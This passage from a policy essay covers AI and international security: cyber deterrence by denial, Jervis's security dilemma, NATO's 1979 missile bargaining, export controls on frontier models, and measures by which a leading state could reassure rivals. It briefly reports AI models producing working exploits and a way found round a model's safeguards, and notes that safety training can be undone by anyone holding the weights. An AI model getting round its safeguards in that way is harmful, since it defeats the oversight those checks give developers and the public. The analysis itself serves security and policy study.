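Safeguards also lose much of their effect once someone releases a comparable model without them. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, to find new flaws.

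Removing safeguards is quick, but it does not by itself create a deterrent either, because a deterrent also needs skilled hackers and a credible threat, which take longer to develop.

### Disrupting attackers before they strike

The American researchers Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who both served on the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, think ideas of deterrence taken from nuclear retaliation fit cyberspace badly. They propose deterrence by denial instead. Unusually, their approach would have a state use its hackers against attackers' operations as well as strengthen its own networks.

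To prepare a cyberattack, attackers rent or hijack servers, write malicious software and gain a foothold in the target's network. A state that gets into their systems during this period can learn their methods, warn the victims or shut the servers down. Libicki objects that good defences rarely deter attackers who have already spent most of their resources on preparing. Disruption partly answers this objection because it can destroy what they have prepared.

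Whether this counts as defence, deterrence or attack depends on the operation.

| Operation | Whose computers | What the attackers lose | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching an ally's network for intruders, at its invitation | The ally's | Their foothold | Defence |
| Publishing samples of the attackers' malware | None | Tools that security software now recognises | Defence |
| Taking over servers that control infected machines | The attackers' or a hosting company's | Access to those machines | Defence by offensive means |
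| Disabling a foreign agency's systems before an expected attack | The foreign state's | The means to attack | Preventive attack |

Any of these operations also deters if someone decides not to attack because they expect to lose their servers or tools. In January 2021, police from several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malware. This protected many people for most of the year, but Emotet was back by November. If defence and deterrence are scored separately, as Snyder does, the operation did well as defence and poorly as deterrence, at least for these criminals.

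Like other defences, disruption deters best when attacks are expensive. Suppose a campaign costs 20 to prepare and brings in 50 if it succeeds. The defender has to stop more than 60% of such campaigns to make them lose money on average. If AI cuts the cost of preparation to 1, the defender has to stop more than 98%. Attackers who spend so little can also start again when they are stopped. Lbath and colleagues cite a security company's account of AI agents breaking into hundreds of online shops for about $25 a target.

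Judged by the five tests, this conversion is fast only for a state that already has access to the attackers' systems. Gaining access can take months, and using it often reveals it to the attackers. The state's hackers can return to their previous work afterwards, but they may have lost that access.

The weakest point is the opponent's belief about what an intrusion is for. An agency that finds American hackers in its network cannot tell whether they came to block its next operation or to prepare one of their own, because both require the same access. It may respond by attacking sooner, or by breaking into more American networks to get warning of the next intrusion. This risk is much smaller when the hackers enter a criminal gang's rented servers than when they enter a foreign ministry's computers. Threats of sabotage under MAIM raise a similar problem.

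### When a defence becomes a deterrent

A defence can turn into an offensive threat without anyone planning it, because every flaw that defenders have found but not yet repaired is a potential weapon. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that an American executive order in June directed the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse for finding flaws with AI and distributing repairs. This could speed up repair considerably, but the NSA could also learn of many flaws months before most users are safe from them. China has had a comparable arrangement since 2021, when it began requiring software makers to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. Companies will report flaws more readily if they trust that the reports won't reach anyone's hackers.

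More commonly, a defence gains deterrent value when its owner reveals it, although the details may help some attackers.

The balance depends on who the attackers are. Suppose ten attackers would each spend 30 on an attack that they think has a 50% chance of working, when the true chance is 20%. Six would gain 100 from a success and four would gain 200. All ten attack, and on average two succeed. If the defender demonstrates its defences convincingly, but the details it reveals raise the true chance to 25%, the six now expect to lose money and give up. The other four still attack, and on average one succeeds.

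The demonstration halves the number of breaches in this case. But if nine of the ten attackers stood to gain 200, breaches would rise from 2 to 2.25, because the demonstration would deter one attacker and help the other nine. If the details raised the chance of success to 40%, all ten would attack and four would succeed. A demonstration therefore makes more sense for a company worried about ordinary criminals than for one already targeted by a determined intelligence agency.

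Some defences are safer to disclose than others. Programs written in memory-safe languages, which prevent certain common errors in how software handles memory, give attackers fewer flaws to find. On Android, the share of vulnerabilities caused by these errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Disclosing the use of these languages helps attackers very little, because they cannot exploit flaws that the software does not have. Disclosing the rules that a security team uses to spot intruders is riskier, because an attacker who knows them can try to avoid detection.

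An independent auditor could help by publishing whether a company passed a security audit without revealing how. Gekker and colleagues list common protocols for auditing AI companies' security among their ten top priorities. They disclose that several of them work for Irregular, which sells such assessments. A certificate would deter attackers only if they believed that weak companies fail, so the auditor would have to fail some companies.

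AI may also let attackers judge how strong a defence is without its owner deliberately revealing anything. If automated attempts to break in become very cheap, many attackers will try, and a strong network may become known as hard to break into. The same attempts would quickly expose owners who had exaggerated their defences.

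## Turning deterrence or defence into cooperation

A network known to be hard to break into may deter criminals, but a rival government may worry about what the owner plans to do while so well protected. A state that wants its strength to lead to cooperation has to address that worry.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's four cases

States that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows threaten nobody, but the large navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize Germany's trade and colonies. British leaders often overlooked this danger to Germany, even though they saw the new German fleet as a threat to Britain.

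The dilemma is worse when trusting the wrong rival would be a disaster. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 10 to a state, arming itself is worth 6 whatever the other side does, and it loses 20 if it trusts a rival that cheats. The state should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least an 87% chance its rival will too. If better backups and repairs reduce the loss from betrayal to 2, a 67% chance is enough. A defence can therefore make cooperation easier without any agreement, provided it doesn't also help its owner attack.

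Jervis distinguished four cases by whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. He wrote long before AI models could find software flaws, so the last column is only a rough fit.

| Case | Jervis's example | Similar AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offence has the advantage and looks like defence | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Searching for flaws in software that users are slow to update |
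| 2. Defence has the advantage but looks like offence | Most periods in history | Searching for flaws in software that its owner repairs quickly |
| 3. Offence has the advantage but looks different from defence | Missile submarines that an enemy could easily hunt | AI-designed vaccines against engineered diseases |
| 4. Defence has the advantage and looks different from offence | Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons | AI that rewrites old programs in memory-safe languages |

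In the first case, attacking can look like the best protection, so even peaceful states behave like aggressors. In the second, states still alarm each other, but each state's weapons add more to its own safety than they take from the safety of others. In the third, an attack may well succeed, but a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defences, and its neighbours get some warning if it starts preparing to attack. In the fourth, peaceful states have little reason to buy offensive weapons.

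Europe appears twice because its leaders wrongly believed that attacking was easier than defending. Governments could make a similar mistake about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that governments will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

The evidence on whether AI favours attack or defence in cyberspace is mixed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests in which teams attacked each other while keeping their own services running. Under strict definitions of a successful defence, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. This does not prove the two were equal, and real organisations have slower staff and older software than contest teams.

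*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines the large American technology firms that got early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds.

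The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody had attacked. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share is weak evidence that defence improved. Chinese and Russian firms may also disclose flaws differently, which makes them an imperfect comparison. A fall in successful attacks, especially on organisations without large security teams, would be stronger evidence for moving cyber capabilities from the first case to the second.

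Telling offence from defence may get harder. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need offensive agents of their own to keep up with AI attackers. If that is right, a rival will learn little from inspecting the tools and more from what their owner does with the results. An independent record showing that a government reports nearly every flaw its models find would be fairly good evidence that it uses the models for defence.

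Nuclear weapons can reverse which systems count as offensive and which as defensive. When peace depends on mutual vulnerability, Jervis counts a shield over cities as offensive, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. He counts submarine missiles as defensive, because they are good for retaliating but bad at finding other submarines. By the same logic, an AI system that tracks submarines is offensive even if its owner wants it only for protection. If peace depended on threats to sabotage AI projects, as under MAIM, a well-protected data centre would look offensive too.

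### Bargaining from strength

In December 1979, NATO tried to use a military build-up to obtain an agreement with the Soviet Union, which had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO ministers decided that the United States would station 572 missiles in Europe from 1983: 108 Pershing II missiles, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, and 464 slower cruise missiles. In the same decision, they offered to negotiate limits.

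For several years the plan seemed to have failed. In 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this kind, and Moscow refused. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived. But in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country sent inspectors to the other's bases.

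Historians disagree about how much the American missiles contributed to this. John Lewis Gaddis argued in 1989 that standing firm had worked. In favour of his view, the final terms were close to Reagan's 1981 offer, and the Soviet Union agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power. Before the deployment, Moscow could keep its SS-20s and hope that protests in Western Europe would stop the American missiles, but once the missiles were in place, it had to give something up to have them removed.

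The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen disputed this account in 1991. He gave more weight to the change in Soviet thinking under Gorbachev, and traced the idea that neither side should have such missiles partly to the West German left. Earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same American missiles without accepting that idea. Gorbachev also made the treaty possible in February 1987 by dropping his demand for limits on SDI, as the physicist Andrei Sakharov had urged. A year after the treaty, he announced his large cuts in tanks and troops without asking NATO for anything in return.

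The American missiles probably affected the terms of the treaty more than they affected the Soviet desire for one. Gorbachev could trade his own missiles for their removal, but the trade required a leader who wanted it. The pressure also carried risks. Some Soviet officials feared a surprise attack in 1983, and historians still argue about how dangerous that autumn was.

MAIM might press states into negotiating in the same way if the threat of sabotage came with an offer, as NATO's threat did. But NATO threatened to put missiles on its own members' territory, and the Soviet Union could protest against that and then return to the talks. Carrying out a threat under MAIM means damaging the rival's property, which could end the talks or start a war.

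Missiles are also easier to bargain away than a secret route into a rival's data centre, because inspectors can count them and watch them being destroyed. A secret route loses its value when its owner reveals it, and the owner cannot prove that it has no others. The two sides would therefore have to offer something visible, such as limits on their own computing power. Delaney's expectation that a worried China would accept such limits is the closest parallel in the MAIM debate to NATO's offer.

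Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty. If AI took over AI research and a decisive lead followed within months, negotiators would not have time to walk out and come back. If MAIM were designed to produce an agreement, states would need to have an offer ready, including what a state would receive for stopping and how others could check that it had stopped, before anyone crossed the line.

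### Sharing defences

If a shield frightens a rival because only one side has it, the owner can offer to share it. Reagan made this offer several times. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told him he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union.

He had other reasons to doubt the offer. If a Soviet shield depended on American parts or software, a later president could cut off the supply. Sharing the technology would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat it, so the Pentagon would have wanted to withhold some of it. Even if the offer was sincere, there would still have been the danger of a long transition in which the shields were only partial.

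Some AI defences are much easier to share than a missile shield. When a model finds a software flaw, for example, a published patch protects users in Beijing as well as in Boston. The model itself is harder to share because it can also help attackers.

Mosk finds that the benefits of restricted access are uneven. Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, found about half as many in the code of firms with Mythos Preview and reported more in the code of firms without it, so those firms also got some of the benefit. But he concludes that the restricted release created a gap in software security between countries.

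Even countries with access cannot count on keeping it. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Bloomberg) that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), Mythos 5 was the upgrade meant for Project Glasswing, which then had about 200 member organisations.

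Gold (2026) reported in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The ban came after Amazon found what the government called a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The government let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June.

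The government was worried about misuse, and nothing in these reports suggests that it wanted to weaken its allies' defences. But Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the order had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that this access can be revoked.

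A rival would have even less reason than an ally to rely on a model that Washington can switch off. The order was also a new kind of restriction. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that American controls had previously concentrated on chips and the tools for making them.

A country that shares access to an AI model can later withdraw it. Releasing the model's weights would solve this problem, because nobody can recall them, but it would also give everyone the means to attack. Rivals would do better to start by sharing software fixes, secure code and warnings about intruders. The United States could promise its allies several months' notice before withdrawing a model. It would be reluctant to promise this to China, and in an emergency it would want to break the promise.

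### Defences that a rival can inspect

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes a more ambitious solution. In *Coercive Cooperation* and *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that advanced AI could help rivals build enormous defences and check that those defences cannot be used to attack. This would move the rivals from Jervis's first case to his fourth. Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

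The first is that AI will greatly increase what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, build and deploy complex systems quickly and on a large scale. If it does, defences that look too expensive today might become affordable. This is possible, but the extra capacity would help attackers too. A state that could build a million interceptors in a few months could probably build a million attack drones in the same time, so its neighbours would have less warning if it decided to attack.

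Drexler also expects deep uncertainty to last. No government in an AI race can know what its rivals will invent or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. He thinks this will make cooperation more attractive as the stakes rise. He is probably right about the uncertainty, but leaders do not always notice it. In 1914, several European governments were confident about how a war would go, although they could not know.

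The third premise is that defence can win through quantity. Drexler argues that if states agree to build far more defences than offensive weapons, the defences can win even if defensive technology is not naturally better than offensive technology. This works for a border that both sides want to close to invaders. It is less reassuring between nuclear powers, which would have to build up their defences together so that neither gained a shield against retaliation first.

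Someone then has to tell the defences from the weapons. Drexler relies on systems with precise built-in limits, checked through structured transparency. In the 1980s he described "active shields", weapons that constrain their own offensive use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists what these would require. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the limits or was secretly building weapons without them. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal and be impossible to fool about whether an attack had begun.

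The limits are the weakest part if they exist only in software. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fortification, because it can't move. An interceptor drone that refuses to cross a border might need only a software update to start crossing it, so an inspection would reveal very little about what the drone would do a day later. Patell and Guest think a geographic limit would be easier to agree on and harder to fool than a rule against striking first, because the weapon has to determine only its location, not who started the war. Physical limits, such as small fuel tanks, would be better still, because fitting 100,000 drones with larger tanks takes time and a rival might notice.

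Drexler next argues that rivals' interests would align once they knew that mutual security was feasible. He illustrates this with stylised payoffs in which each side gets 95 if both cooperate. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the first gets 100 and the second loses 100. If both seek domination, each could gain or lose 100.

Without inspection, cooperation isn't the obvious choice, even though the difference between 95 and 100 is small. If its rival cooperates, a government does slightly better by seeking domination. If its rival seeks domination, the government loses 100 by cooperating but averages zero by competing, assuming even chances. Seeking domination is therefore better in both cases, which is why Drexler says states need mutual confidence before they will choose cooperation.

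Inspection can make cheating less attractive. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheat, the other side starts competing in time to reduce the cheat's expected payoff to zero. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%, and even mediocre inspectors could do better than that. But if a government values peace at 60 instead of 95, the chance of catching it has to be at least 40% to deter it. Drexler admits that his figures may undervalue defeating an enemy or recovering sacred territory. A government that cares about such things would need much closer monitoring.

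Drexler's last premise is that governments would prepare plans while continuing to compete, and turn to cooperation late, when the dangers had become obvious. To overcome ignorance, inertia and distrust, a state that understood the opportunity could press its rival to accept a deal that would benefit both. Drexler calls this "coercive cooperation". He prefers that the state warn its rival about what would happen anyway, such as the risk of destruction in an arms race that neither side controls, rather than threaten to punish it.

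Early planning makes sense because it takes few resources and commits nobody. Acting late is more dangerous because both sides would be rearranging their forces when they were most afraid. Drexler says that the state applying pressure might naturally step up its military preparations if the other refused. The other government would have trouble telling such a warning from a threat.

Inspectors would also have to keep up with AI-driven production. If factories make 100 weapons a month and inspectors visit every three months, a cheat could build 300 between visits, or 30,000 if AI raises output to 10,000 a month. Continuous monitoring might deal with this, but the two sides would need it working before they started building.

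The possibility Drexler identifies deserves study, and his proposal explains more fully than most why a rival might want to join. His premises about capacity and uncertainty are plausible, but those about inspection and a safe transition, which matter most for cooperation, have the least evidence. A sensible first test would be small, such as two governments checking each other's short-range air defences around a few data centres.

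### How a leading state could reassure others

Drexler's arrangement needs both sides to take part. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do alone to persuade other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call this restraint, and defend it as being in America's own interest because it is meant to make a preventive attack less likely.

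They identify two obstacles. First, a leading state's power may grow so much that penalties that look large today become trivial. Second, its intentions may change, because voters replace governments and leaders may become more ambitious when domination looks possible. In June 2026, the US government banned foreign access to two AI models and fully reversed the ban within 18 days. A foreign leader could reasonably doubt that any promise about AI would last ten years.

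A promise is most believable when a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to make it. Spending money alone does not meet this standard. If the United States gave $100 billion to foreign hospitals to show goodwill, other states could not tell from the gift whether its government was peaceful or aggressive. A peaceful government might give the money to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive one would have even more reason to, since it would gain more from surviving until it was dominant.

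In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. This condition is very hard to meet, because the gain could be enormous.

Real rivals are uncertain, so restraint may not need to meet that standard. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, an 80% chance that the United States will get it first, and a 70% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The overall risk of being destroyed is about 45%. If the rival counts being destroyed as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 40, it attacks whenever the risk is above 40%. Measures that reduce the 70% to 60% would lower the overall risk to 38%, which is enough to prevent the war.

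Patell and Guest propose a wide range of measures. The judgements in the last column are rougher than theirs but are based on the same two obstacles.

| Measure | What breaking the promise would cost | How believable |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private assurances, and appointing officials with a record of restraint | Some reputation | Weak alone, because a new government can replace both |
| Rules in AI models' specifications to respect other countries' sovereignty | Time to remove the rules | Weak unless outsiders can check the models in use |
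| A stronger role for Congress in first strikes and covert action | Delay and a political fight | Moderate, but weaker if an attack could finish in hours |
| Chips that prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities | New chips, or a way round the controls | Potentially strong, but the technology may take years |
| A large share of America's AI chips in a country it does not control | Losing those chips | Fairly strong if the share is large |
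| A system that automatically disables American assets after a first strike | The disabled assets | Strong on paper, but nobody knows how to make the trigger reliable |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Rebuilding the arsenal | Strongest if rivals could verify it, which they cannot yet do |

The specifications in the table set out how developers think a model should behave. Training does not reliably make a model follow them, and someone with access to the weights can easily undo much of that training. A public rule about sovereignty may still be worth having, because its removal would warn other countries if they could see it.

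The measures involving Congress have a better chance of working soon. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force and closing exceptions that can keep covert operations secret from most of its members. They warn that the definitions in such laws could leave gaps. One earlier bill covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so a quick AI-run attack that used no soldiers could fall outside it. They also admit that some of these changes might alarm rivals by leading them to expect new AI weapons.

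Keeping AI chips abroad is the most interesting of the costly measures. The United States could use the chips remotely for ordinary work, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike money, chips would still matter to a state that had become very powerful through AI, at least until it could easily make more. If a government kept 40% of its computing power abroad, any attempt to use AI to dominate other countries would begin by putting that 40% at risk.

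But the United States would give a foreign government great power over the US economy, and the data centres would be tempting targets for spies and saboteurs. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this danger by preparing to destroy the chips quickly. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

Automatic penalties have at least one precedent. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed any participant to start a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to accept them as valid. A rule can trigger a penalty without a new vote, but other governments still decide whether to enforce it. A machine that shut down military data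 centres would not need their help. However, a false alarm could leave the United States defenceless, and an enemy might try to cause one.

Governments are therefore least ready to adopt the measures that would most reassure a frightened rival. Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker ones. If each made the rival a little less worried, together they might be enough to keep it from attacking. The United States could begin with public rules on how its agencies use AI, early notice to Congress of AI-enabled operations, and regular talks in which it asked foreign officials which of these measures they found credible.
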